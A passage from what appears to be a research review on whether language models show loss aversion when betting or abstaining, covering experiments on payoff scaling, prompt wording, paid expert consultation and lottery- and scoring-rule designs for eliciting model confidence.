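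Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that research on human biases could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in language models. This experiment is poor evidence for that, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. Someone with a λ of 1.96 would accept a loss of $3 and refuse one of $4, which gives a score of 1.75 on this scale. GPT-4o's score of 1.79 may therefore show only that it followed the instruction. The invented coin-toss experiment is better evidence of copying. But its report was in the prompt, and a paper may have much less influence as one of millions of training documents.

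The models also copied choices that revealed nothing about people's preferences. The prompt introduced two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and mentioned that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, which is worth less. GPT-4o inferred every time that people liked Tenits better. Both models then became more willing to take a sure payment in Tenits than one in Tanas when the alternative was a lottery that paid in either currency.

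Copying was less common when it reduced the expected payoff. In a version where people really favoured one currency, 37.5% of runs followed them when doing so didn't reduce the expected payoff, compared with 17% when it halved it. When GPT-4o decided about all six coin tosses at once, the description of other people affected only the toss with equal gains and losses, where loss aversion doesn't reduce the expected payoff.

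### When the gamble comes with a story

The story around a gamble can change a model's choices even when the odds stay the same. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models a choice between a guaranteed half point, a 50% chance of one point and a 25% chance of two. All three options are worth half a point on average. The models were GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. The scenario first described the points as either gains or losses avoided, and each model made every choice 25 times.

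Prospect theory predicts that people will take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. This tendency is separate from λ, which Payne's experiment could not estimate because it had no mixed gambles. The scenarios produced very different results.

| Scenario | Option | Chosen when avoiding losses | Chosen when seeking gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching a championship game | Riskiest | 86% | 1% |
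| Changing career | Safest | 87% | 42% |
| Merging two companies | Safest | 66% | 62% |
| Responding to a border dispute | Middle | 75% | 32% |

The models took more risks to avoid losses in the championship game and the border dispute, but fewer in the career scenario. The difference was small in the merger. Payne concludes that models learn different attitudes to risk from the language of different subjects.

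The championship result may have a simpler explanation. The team was 15 points behind with two minutes left in the version about avoiding losses, but the score was level in the version about gains. A coach who is 15 points behind gains little from a guaranteed half point, and GPT-4o's stated reason for its choice was roughly this. The choice may therefore reflect the goal of winning the game, which the points in the prompt didn't capture.

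Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choice in mathematical symbols, without a story. The models almost always declared the three options equal, which Payne takes as evidence that the bias lies in the language. But the symbols defined an outcome's value as the number of points gained, which amounts to an instruction to be risk neutral. When the models had to pick one option, they took the certain half point in all 399 valid answers. Settling ties this way can push an estimate of λ slightly above 1.

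Models that reasoned at length were about as sensitive to Payne's stories as the other models, whereas Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models mostly ignored whether an option was a gain or a loss. The stories may have mattered more because Payne's options all had the same expected value. For example, o3 often worked out that the expected values were equal and then chose for other reasons, such as the danger of escalating a conflict.

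### What λ means for a model with nothing to lose

The models bet imaginary money, so a high λ can't be a reaction to real losses. It might be a pattern learned from human writing. In that case, we might expect models to also describe losses as feeling stronger than equal gains. But when Marks and Vollberg asked the nine models to rate how a win or a loss would feel, from −50 to +50, eight of them rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 or more at about +50 and equally large losses at about −26.

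Llama 3.1 405B showed the same pattern before being trained as a chat assistant, although Marks and Vollberg treat this result as preliminary. They suggest that the pattern could come from the training text, because people use positive words more often than negative ones. So learning from human writing may not make a model loss averse, even though people often are. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in a single list, their ratings became nearly proportional to the amounts, and the extra weight on gains disappeared or reversed.

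If λ were a stable preference, it should stay roughly the same when the wording changes. GPT-5 nano's λ did stay roughly the same across three ways of presenting the gambles, but Qwen2.5-72B's ranged from 0.93 to 1.74 depending on which people the prompt described, and GPT-4o's ranged from 1.04 to 1.79. A single line about fear made Qwen3-4B refuse every gamble. An estimate of λ therefore describes a model's choices under a particular prompt and may not carry over to another. When the prompt gives plain odds and no story, a value near 1 most likely means that the model calculates the expected payoff.

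### From coin tosses to bets on answers

If the estimates did carry over, loss aversion would barely affect most recent models' bets. A model with a λ between 1.03 and 1.19 should bet high at even odds once it is 51% to 54% sure of its answer. Wording could matter more, since Qwen2.5-72B should need to be 64% sure to bet high after reading about loss-averse people, compared with 48% after reading about gain seekers.

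None of these studies had models bet on their own answers, and none of the experiments on bets and abstentions described earlier measured λ with mixed gambles. We can only compare separate experiments on the same model, and in those comparisons λ predicts the model's behaviour badly. GPT-5 nano's λ of 1.03 implies that it should answer only when it is at least 91% sure if the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the reward for a right one. In the RiskEval experiment, it answered nearly every graduate-level science question at such penalties, although it was usually much less sure than that. GPT-4o's λ of 1.09 implies a threshold of 90% when the penalty is 8 points, but at that penalty it refused to answer only 6% of Wu and colleagues' science questions and got many of the others wrong.

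The prompts differed, so this comparison is rough. But a coin toss is also an easier decision, because the prompt gives the probability and the model only has to do the arithmetic. Ge and colleagues found that when they replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, conversational models moved much further from maximising expected winnings, while the leading reasoning models changed less. A model betting on its own answer has neither stated odds nor a list of past payoffs to work from.

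A direct test would offer one model the same stakes on two bets, a lottery with a stated 70% chance of winning and an answer that the model is 70% sure of. Wang, Krajbich and colleagues made a similar comparison with students, who were more cautious about cards they had to learn about than about odds they could see. If a model bet high on the lottery but low on the answer, loss aversion alone couldn't explain the difference, because the possible loss would be the same on both.

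## Whether stake size and wording change a model's bets

After answering a question, a model can choose whether to bet that it was right. A bet wins 1 point if the answer is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, while declining scores nothing. An experimenter could multiply both amounts by 100, raise only the loss to 4 points, or call the points dollars. Only the larger loss should affect a model that maximises its expected score, although any of these changes can make the bet seem more serious. The larger loss raises the confidence needed to bet from 50% to 80%, and the other two changes leave it at 50%. A loss-averse model needs more confidence to bet, but its threshold should also move only when the ratio of loss to gain changes.

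Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* that multiplying every payoff by the same number should leave choices unchanged only if the subject cares only about the stated payoffs and isn't affected by how the numbers are written. People don't always behave this way, and Fleming and Dolan's participants bet high less often as the high stake rose.

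### Multiplying every payoff

Zong and colleagues seem to have come closest to changing only the stake on a model's own answers, in a check they ran on GPT-5 mini with 14,267 questions. Their usual payoffs were 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and, in some prompts, 0.4 for "I don't know". They multiplied these by 10, 100 and 1,000. Some of the prompts that rewarded abstaining also included their principles about truth and evidence. These are the shares of questions that the model answered.

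| Payoffs multiplied by | No reward for abstaining | Reward for abstaining | Reward and principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.8% | 68.9% | 56.4% |
| 10 | 83.1% | 64.0% | 54.9% |
| 100 | 84.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 66.5% | 58.3% |

The shares move by a few points but don't rise or fall steadily with the stakes. Zong and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the relative size of the payoffs, not their absolute size.

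GPT-5 mini didn't respond much to the relative size of the rewards and penalties either. When the researchers raised only the penalty, from 1 point to 100, the model should have answered only if it was more than 99% sure. It still answered 69% of the questions and got over 40% of those wrong, losing an average of about 29 points per question. In another version, "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, so the model should never have answered. The published error rates imply that it answered about 43% of the time. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found in RiskEval that larger penalties barely changed how often models abstained.

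A model that ignores the stakes will bet the same way when they are all multiplied by 1,000, so passing this test is informative only if the model also changes its bets when the ratio between the stakes changes.

Mentioning a reward for abstaining affected GPT-5 mini more than the size of the reward did. A reward of 0.2 points cut the share of questions it answered from 85% to 69%. Raising the reward to 0.8 points cut the share only to 65%, even though the confidence needed to answer rose from 60% to 90%. The model may have been 60% to 90% confident in few of its answers, which would explain part of the difference.

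Some newer models become more cautious as the amounts grow, at least when the prompt states the odds. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a certain sum and a gamble with an even chance of paying a smaller or larger amount. The gamble's two outcomes were always half and one and a half times their average, which ranged from $10 to $10 million.

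Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued the gamble at about 5% less than its average payoff when the stake was $10, and about 15% less when it was $10 million. Over the same range, the discount grew from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two older or smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, valued the gamble within 4% of its average payoff at every stake.

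Loss aversion can't easily explain this, because nobody could lose money in these gambles. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices at the two extremes resemble those of a person with logarithmic utility and savings of about $6 million, who would hardly care about the risk at $10. Sonnet 5 was more cautious than logarithmic utility can explain, since it can't produce a discount above 13% on these gambles. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from human writing to be careful with large sums, or that safety training may have made them more careful when more is at stake.

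Han and colleagues found less orderly effects in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Five commercial models played 10,000 games against copies of themselves. The researchers multiplied the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the best strategy unchanged. The models' cooperation rates changed anyway, often in opposite directions.

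When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more when called cooperative. An attitude to risk can hardly explain this reversal. The models may handle a penalty of 0.06 differently from a penalty of 6, so an experiment on stake size should avoid comparing decimals with whole numbers.

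### Paying for help that can only lose points

Models can also respond to a penalty in the wrong direction. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open-weight models a choice between answering a question themselves and consulting an expert. The models were Gemma-4-E4B, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and four sizes of Qwen3, all with extended reasoning turned off. A right answer from either the model or the expert earned 1 point, and a wrong one earned 0. The model could also lose points for consulting, through a fixed fee and a charge for waiting, whether or not the expert was right.

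Each model saw 2,291 multiple-choice questions under 54 combinations of expert accuracy, fee and waiting cost. It replied with a single digit, using 1 to 4 to choose an answer and 5 to consult. Consulting resembles declining to bet on one's own answer, except that the expert's answer can also win a point. If the expert is right with probability a and consulting costs c points in total, a model with confidence p should consult when

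p < a − c.

For instance, if the expert is 80% accurate and consulting costs 0.1, the model should consult when it is less than 70% sure. You et al. measured p in a separate prompt that mentioned neither the expert nor the costs. They based it on the model's log-probabilities and used other questions to adjust it to match the model's accuracy.

The waiting penalty went up to 1.5 points. At that level, a model that consults scores at most −0.5 points, while one that answers for itself scores at least 0. Even so, the seven models consulted on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials.

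Raising the waiting cost from 0 to 0.1 points should have reduced consultation by 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, but in four of the seven models consultation rose by 12 to 14 percentage points. Six of the seven consulted more often at the highest waiting cost than when the cost was zero.

All seven models consulted the expert more when they were less confident, so they weren't choosing at random. But the expert's accuracy had little effect on how often they consulted it. When consulting was free, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased consultation by 42 to 72 points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

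You and colleagues also ran a shorter test on 46 models, including closed ones such as GPT-6 Sol. At the highest waiting cost, 28 of them reliably consulted on more than 5% of questions, and 16 on more than half. The comparison is rough because the models replied in different formats and some received only 100 questions, but the mistake clearly extends beyond the original seven models.

### Loss aversion or a misread payoff

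Loss aversion should make models slightly less inclined to consult an expert when consulting deducts points, but four of the models consulted more often. If the expert is 80% accurate and consulting deducts 0.1 points, a model that consults either gains 0.9 points or loses 0.1. Consulting is therefore worth 0.70 points on average to a neutral model and 0.68 to one with a λ of 2.

At the highest waiting cost, even the best result of consulting is worse than the worst result of answering, so any model that prefers more points to fewer should answer for itself, regardless of its loss aversion (λ) or risk preference.

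You et al. also moved the deduction to the other option, so that models lost points for answering by themselves. This should make them consult more, and loss aversion should strengthen the effect when only wrong answers lose points. But in six of the seven models, moving the deduction changed the response to it by less than the payoffs implied. The exception was Qwen3-32B, whose response was close to correct, but when only wrong answers lost points, both it and SmolLM3-3B responded in the wrong direction.

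A misreading of the payoffs could explain much of this. If a model takes any mention of a cost or a wait as a hint that the expert matters, it should consult more whenever the prompt mentions a cost, respond little to the amount, and behave much the same whichever option carries the cost. It might even consult more when the stated cost is zero. In an experiment by You and colleagues, five of the seven models consulted more often when told that no points were at stake but that the expert would reply after 0 seconds than when the prompt didn't mention a wait, by 0.7 to 23 percentage points.

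Alternatively, the models may treat a high price as a sign of a good expert, as people sometimes do. This explanation is less convincing because the prompt stated the expert's accuracy and the models barely responded to it.

In separate tests without knowledge questions, all seven models identified the stated cost at least 97% of the time and the larger of two numbers at least 98% of the time. But when they had to combine the probabilities and the cost to find the option with the higher expected score, they were right on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials. Always choosing the same option would have been right on 50%. When the prompt supplied both expected scores, the models were right on 83.4% to 99.7% of trials.

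Poor arithmetic is therefore part of the problem, but doing the arithmetic for the models didn't fix their decisions on real questions. When the prompt gave the expected score from consulting, introducing a small penalty still raised consultation in all seven models. In another experiment on three of the models, a table with both expected scores lowered the accuracy of their own answers by 6 to 36 percentage points, and none of them reliably scored more points overall. The extra numbers seem to have interfered with answering the question.

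No single misreading explains every model's choices. Gemma, for example, consulted more often when a cost was first introduced, but its rate then fell slightly, from 62% of trials to 56%, as the cost rose further. An experimenter who assumed that its choices reflected only confidence and loss aversion would still misjudge both.

### Waits, bets and praise

You et al. tested the effect of wording by describing the same deduction as a wait. On a set of science questions, this reduced consultation by 2.6 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and increased it by 4.9 in Gemma. The change in wording should have had no effect, though these shifts are small compared with the models' other errors.

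The results were odder in a later experiment, where Phi-4-mini had to calculate the points penalty from a server's expected delay, at 0.01 points per second. It consulted on 68.6% of questions with no delay, 29.7% with a 20-second delay and 70.8% with a 150-second delay. Someone who tested only the shorter delays would have concluded that the model was sensitive to the penalty.

The word "bet" can make a model more cautious. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared differently worded prompts that set the same threshold for acting. When the prompt described acting as placing a bet, weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act. Researchers who used only bets could easily mistake this effect for loss aversion. The strongest models showed little of it, and GPT-5.6 Terra followed the stated thresholds more closely than Gemma 3 4B or Qwen3 32B.

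Mikaelson and colleagues' results show why it helps to distinguish rewording a bet from changing its consequences. They offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and found how many guaranteed tokens each model would accept instead. With most of 37 rewordings of the gamble, this number barely changed for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. For Claude Opus 5, it varied by up to 0.86 tokens.

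The researchers then told models that the tokens would determine something else, such as how much computing power a model received or how much money a person received. Eight of nine models responded, nearly always by becoming more cautious. Gemini, which the rewordings had not affected, would accept 0.67 fewer guaranteed tokens in place of the bet when each token was worth $10 to a person. This may be reasonable, since people often prefer a safe sum of money. Changing "points" to "dollars" may therefore change more than the wording if the model takes the dollars to be someone's money.

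*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested different wordings with models bidding in auctions, including one that presented every outcome as a gain. None of the rewordings consistently improved the models' bidding. But this doesn't show whether the gain wording reduced loss aversion, because the experiment measured how well the models played, and a model could become bolder without playing better.

Praise in a prompt may also affect how models express doubt. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B maths problems with prompts that praised either caution or confident, concise answers. The model hedged in 12.5% to 16.7% of its replies to prompts praising caution and in 4.2% of its replies to prompts praising confidence. It made four confident errors with the cautious wording and eight with the confident wording.

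Chance could explain both differences, because each percentage comes from only 24 replies. A wrong answer counted as a "confident" error if it contained no refusal and no word such as "might" or "probably", so the model may have changed its wording without becoming more or less sure. The prompt also included praise for hedging when uncertain, so the model may have hedged more just to follow the prompt.

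### Training models to respond to payoffs

Training can greatly reduce the points models lose through bad choices without making their choices consistent. You et al. used three methods to train Qwen3-4B, Gemma-4-E4B and SmolLM3-3B to choose between answering and consulting. They measured regret, the expected points a model loses by choosing the worse option. On new questions with similar payoffs, regret fell by 59% to 87%, from at least 0.10 points per question to at most 0.04.

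The models may have achieved much of this improvement without learning how to respond to the payoffs. The researchers also trained a copy of Qwen3-4B on prompts that paired the payoffs from one example with the correct choice for another. This copy couldn't learn the right response to the payoffs, but its regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% when the same method used the correct payoffs. It could have improved only by consulting less often.

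The models also became less consistent after training. You and colleagues gave them sets of three prompts with different accuracies and costs but the same expected score from consulting, so a model should have made the same choice on all three. The models made inconsistent choices in 5% to 10% of these sets before training and in 11% to 31% afterwards. The low figures before training are weak evidence of good judgment, since a model that ignores payoffs will be perfectly consistent. Training seems to have made the models respond to accuracy and cost without teaching them to weigh the two correctly.

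Training a model to write out the calculation worked better in a simpler task. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had models predict outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, then either act on the prediction or pass the decision to a person. The prompt gave an accuracy figure for similar cases. When it also said that a mistake was four times as bad as passing the decision on, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 63.9% of the time, barely more than the 62.0% without that information. With both that information and extended reasoning, it made the right choice 78.8% of the time.

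The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B to multiply the error rate by the cost before deciding. Its choices became almost perfect, including on film recommendations, which it hadn't seen in training, and when the prompt gave the cost in dollars or in different words. However, the training had included four ways of stating the cost, so this doesn't show that the model could handle entirely new wording.

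The model also depended on the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without it, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with that number. It was then right only 48% to 68% of the time when the penalty for a mistake was four times the penalty for passing the decision on. A model betting on its own answer also lacks an accuracy figure.

### An experiment that changes only the stake

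No published experiment seems to have varied only the stake while a language model bet on its own answers. The closest is a check by Zong and colleagues, in which a single model chose whether to answer instead of betting. The researchers also asked for the model's confidence in the same prompt, which can change its decision. When they removed that request from their full prompt, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56% to 25%.

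A better experiment would separate the model's answer, its confidence and its bet. The model would answer each question once, before the prompt mentioned any payoffs, and the researchers would keep that answer throughout. Otherwise the prospect of a bet might change the answer, although Todasco found that betting improved accuracy only slightly and unreliably.

The researchers would then measure confidence in a separate conversation, as Kumaran and colleagues did. Kumaran's team showed the model its earlier answer and asked it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points. The researchers would use log-probabilities as a second measure.

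In a third conversation, the model would see its answer again and decide whether to bet on it. Each answer would appear with small and large stakes, different penalty ratios, and payoffs in points, dollars or coins. The table gives the betting thresholds that several explanations predict, where the stake is the number of points won for a right answer and k is the penalty ratio. The curvature matches Fleming and Dolan's model with exponents of 0.7 for gains and 0.9 for losses.

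| How the model decides | Stake 1, k = 1 | Stake 100, k = 1 | Stake 1, k = 4 | Stake 100, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Loss aversion (λ = 2) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Unequal curvature, no extra weight on losses | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Fixed reluctance to bet, worth half a point | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Ignores the payoffs, bets when 70% sure | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

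Testing every combination of stake and ratio separates all five of these. A single stake and ratio would not separate them. Varying only the stake would also fail, because the threshold stays the same both for a loss-averse model and for one that ignores the payoffs.

The wording could also change which outcomes count as losses. In an even-odds bet, the prompt could give the model 1 point before it decides. The model would keep that point if it declined, finish with 2 if it bet and was right, and finish with none if it bet and was wrong. Betting would still gain or lose 1 point, but no total would fall below zero. A loss-averse model might bet more often if it treated only totals below zero as losses, but not if it also counted losing the first point as a loss.

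The results of You et al. suggest adding, as a check, some bets that lose points whether the answer is right or wrong. If a model accepts these, it isn't using the payoffs properly, and its other bets can't provide a trustworthy λ.

The questions would also need to produce a wide range of confidence, especially between 50% and 95%. If a model were either 40% or 99% sure of every answer, all five rows of the table would predict the same bets.

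## Payoff designs that remove the effect of loss aversion

A low bet is hard to interpret because the subject may have chosen it to limit the possible loss, not because of low confidence. Experimenters can avoid this by offering two gambles with the same payoffs, so that neither is the safe option. After answering a question, the subject chooses between betting on the answer and playing a lottery with a stated chance q of winning. Either way, a win pays £1 and a loss costs £1.

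Suppose the subject values the win at V and the loss at v, and has confidence p in the answer. The bet on the answer is worth pV + (1 − p)v, and the lottery is worth qV + (1 − q)v. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(p − q)(V − v).

The second bracket is positive for anyone who prefers winning to losing, so the subject should bet on the answer exactly when p is greater than q. Loss aversion lowers v, which makes the second bracket larger but can't change which option is better. Curved utility can't change it either, and nor can misweighting probabilities, as long as the subject misweights p and q alike.

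For example, someone who is 70% sure and weighs losses three times as heavily as gains would stake 50 pence rather than £1 on their answer. The same person would still choose their answer over a lottery with a 60% chance of winning.

### Finding p by varying the lottery

One choice shows only whether p is above or below q. Dienes and Seth's no-loss task, for instance, compared people's confidence with a single 50% chance. To find p, the experimenter varies q and looks for the point where the subject switches from the answer to the lottery. If the subject is consistent, seven choices are enough to find p to within one percentage point, because each choice halves the remaining range. With a language model, the experimenter could keep the answer fixed and present each lottery in a new conversation.

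Economists use this method with people. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), participants chose between two ways to win $3. One paid out if an estimate they had given was within three percentage points of the truth, and the other paid out with a stated probability. The probability at which they switched from the first to the second measured their confidence in the estimate. *Explaining the BDM* traces the idea to Leonard Savage's work in 1954 and credits David Grether with proposing the method in 1981 and Edi Karni with the formal analysis in 2009.

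In a shorter version, the subject reports a confidence r, and the experimenter then draws q at random between 0 and 1. If q is below r, the subject bets on the answer, and otherwise plays the lottery. The subject's overall chance of winning is

pr + (1 − r²)/2,

which is highest when r equals p. The reward for precision is small, though. Someone who is 60% sure but reports 80% lowers their chance of winning by only two percentage points.

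People may also fail to see why honest reporting is in their interest. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compared asking for a number with a "clock" version, in which the lottery's chance of winning rises until the participant prefers the lottery. The clock version gave more accurate results when enough of the participants were naive.

The proof also assumes that the subject cares only about the prizes. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, found that people like to bet on their own ability, and estimated that this made participants report beliefs about themselves 18% higher than their true ones. At that rate, someone who was 60% sure would choose the lottery only if its chance of winning was above about 71%.

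An experimenter could check a language model for some biases of this kind by also offering it a bet that its answer is wrong. The two switching points should add up to 100%. If the model switches at 75% when betting that it is right and at 35% when betting that it is wrong, it probably favours any bet on the answer by about five points, and its confidence is about 70%. But the check would miss a preference for betting that its own answer is right, because that preference could raise the first switching point and lower the second by the same amount.

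A bigger problem for language models is that they have to compare p with q, and the models that could consult an expert mostly ignored the expert's stated accuracy. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this comparison without requiring the models to judge their own confidence. The prompt showed a model its earlier answer, gave the probability that the answer was correct, and let the model either submit that answer or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned nothing, and abstaining earned t points, so the model should have submitted the answer only if the stated probability was above t.

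Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring t and 1 means following the rule exactly. Larger models may do better, but the lottery design can't measure the confidence of a model that fails at this comparison.

### What fixed payoffs can't do

Ferraioli and colleagues examined how much an experimenter can achieve by changing only the amounts that people win and lose, without a lottery. In their first design, the subject reports a number between 0 (sure that there was no signal) and 1 (sure that there was one). The subject wins a fixed amount if the number is on the correct side of 0.5 and loses the same amount if it is on the wrong side.

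In this design, people can't do better than to report their confidence honestly, however loss-averse they are. But the design gives them no reason to be precise, because someone who is 90% sure earns just as much by reporting 0.6 as by reporting 0.9.

Their second design solves this by making the payoffs depend on the report. If the report x is at least 0.5, the subject wins 1.5x² − x³ if there was a signal and loses x³ if there wasn't. A report of 0.6 can win 0.32 or lose 0.22, while a report of 0.9 can win 0.49 or lose 0.73. For someone who gives the signal a probability p of at least 0.5, the average payoff changes with x at the rate 3x(p − x), so it rises until x reaches p and then falls. An honest report is now the single best strategy, but only for someone who weighs gains and losses equally. An experimenter who knows a person's λ can correct for loss aversion by multiplying the winnings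 by λ.

Ferraioli and colleagues prove that no design of this type can make honesty the single best strategy for every λ. Suppose a bold choice wins an extra G if right and loses an extra L if wrong. Someone who is guessing between two options will prefer the cautious choice only if λ is above G/L, and someone who is 75% sure will prefer the bold one only if λ is below 3G/L. If G and L are equal, the design works for λ between 1 and 3. Changing G and L moves this range, but no fixed amounts can cover every λ.

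The proof assumes that payoffs depend only on the signal and the subject's report, so it doesn't apply to designs with a random lottery. If the lottery's chance of winning, q, is 51%, a subject who is guessing should strictly prefer the lottery, and one who is more than 51% sure should strictly prefer to bet on their answer, whatever their loss aversion λ.

However, a lottery doesn't remove the effect of people's expectations about the next signal, because those expectations affect p. Ferraioli and colleagues suggest asking people for their expectations before each trial, but to separate these from what people saw, the experimenter would need to know how people combine the two. Choosing signals at random should also help if people form expectations only when they notice a pattern.

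### Handing a question to a teammate

The closest test of the lottery design with language models is the Delegate Game, which Ackerman (2025) ran with 17 models in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. The model either answered each question or passed it to a teammate, and the goal was for the team to get as many right as possible. A correct answer counted the same whoever gave it, and neither player could lose points. Delegating was therefore like entering a lottery with a chance of winning equal to the teammate's accuracy, so a model should delegate whenever that accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

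The prompt didn't state the teammate's accuracy. Instead, it listed 50 earlier questions and showed which of them the teammate had got right.

The team can score higher in this game than either player alone if the model can identify which questions its teammate is more likely to get right. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest, while the teammate has a 60% chance on every question. Either player alone would average 60%, but the team would average 75% if the model delegated the hard half.

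Of the 17 models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ever part of a team that outscored both of its members working alone. Its team did so by 5.4 percentage points on graduate-level science and 8.6 on obscure facts. In most other cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member would have alone.

Ackerman also measured how closely the models' choices followed their confidence, after accounting for visible signs of difficulty such as a question's topic and length. The correlation between choosing to answer a question and having answered it correctly earlier was at most 0.3. Where token probabilities were available, the best model's choices had a correlation of nearly 0.5 with its earlier certainty. Newer models generally did better.

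Correctness is a harsh standard for these choices, because even the models' token probabilities were only weakly or moderately related to it. But other results also suggest that the models used the information they had poorly. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those. Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some rarely delegated even to one with a perfect record. OpenAI's models were especially unlikely to delegate. The lottery proof doesn't account for a preference for answering, so an experimenter who inferred the models' confidence directly from these choices would overestimate it.

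Some models may also have misjudged q or invented information about themselves. When Claude Opus 4.1 explained its choices, it tracked the teammate's record fairly well. The prompt gave it no feedback on its own answers, but it sometimes made up a score for itself, giving 22% in one reply and 64% in another.

Ackerman compared the Delegate Game with a simpler one in which a model could pass or answer, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. Choices in the simpler game were more closely related to how hard the model thought people would find the question. This suggests that having a teammate makes models rely less on such cues, though the two games differed in more than the possible loss. One teammate is also not enough to recover p, because each choice shows only whether p seems higher or lower than that teammate's q.

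### Scoring rules and their distortion

A scoring rule pays subjects according to the confidence they report, so they don't have to choose between gambles. The quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, penalises the squared gap between the report r and the outcome. The penalty is (1 − r)² for a right answer and r² for a wrong one, and its average is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

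Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is smallest when r equals p. The logarithmic rule scores a right answer as log r and a wrong one as log(1 − r). Its average score is also highest when r equals p, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

| Report | Quadratic penalty if right | Quadratic penalty if wrong | Logarithmic penalty if right | Logarithmic penalty if wrong |
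|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Both are proper scoring rules for someone who maximises the expected score. Loss aversion can distort them if some scores are gains and others are losses. Suppose an experimenter centres the quadratic rule so that a report of 0.5 scores zero. A right answer then scores 0.25 − (1 − r)², and a wrong one scores 0.25 − r². For reports above 0.5, a right answer is a gain and a wrong one is a loss, so a loss-averse subject tries to maximise

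p[0.25 − (1 − r)²] + λ(1 − p)[0.25 − r²].

At the best report, a small change in r neither helps nor hurts, so p(1 − r) = λ(1 − p)r. Solving for r gives

r = p/(p + λ(1 − p)).

A subject with confidence p reports more than 0.5 only if p is above λ/(1 + λ), the same threshold as for a high bet at even odds. If p is above 0.5 but not above this threshold, the subject does best to report exactly 0.5. Reporting less is unattractive because gains and losses swap below 0.5.

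| True confidence | Report if λ = 1.2 | Report if λ = 1.5 | Report if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Loss aversion has a large effect on reported confidence when λ is 2, but a small one for most recent language models, if their λ estimates from coin tosses also apply here. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's λ of 1.19 would lead it to report a confidence of 0.90 as 0.88.

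The formula holds for the quadratic rule and for any other proper scoring rule with gains for right answers and losses for wrong ones. Counting losses λ times has the same effect as dividing the odds of being right by λ, so the subject reports the confidence that matches those lower odds. Ferraioli and colleagues' second design distorts reports in the same way.

A simple remedy is to add 0.75 to every score in the centred rule. The lowest possible score is then zero, so there are no losses for λ to multiply. But this works only if the subject treats zero as the dividing line between gains and losses. A subject that expects to score 0.8 may treat 0.4 as a loss. Curved utility can still distort the report.

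Paying in chances of winning a single prize removes the effect of curved utility as well. A score of 0.8 becomes an 80% chance of the prize, so anyone who wants the prize should try to maximise their average score. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) present this in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* as a general way to get honest reports from people whose attitudes to risk are unknown.

Paying people in chances to win a prize doesn't always work as well in practice as in theory. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) reports that this method had reliably made people risk neutral when the odds were stated, and then tests it on people's own beliefs. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* cites evidence that people struggle with a scoring rule paid this way, even when told the true probability.

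Choosing between lotteries may be easier than reporting a probability under a quadratic scoring rule. Holt and Smith (2016), in *Belief Elicitation with a Synchronized Lottery Choice Menu*, gave people a task in which the correct probability could be calculated. People gave more correct answers and made smaller errors with a menu of lottery choices than with a quadratic scoring rule.

### Describing a reward and training on it

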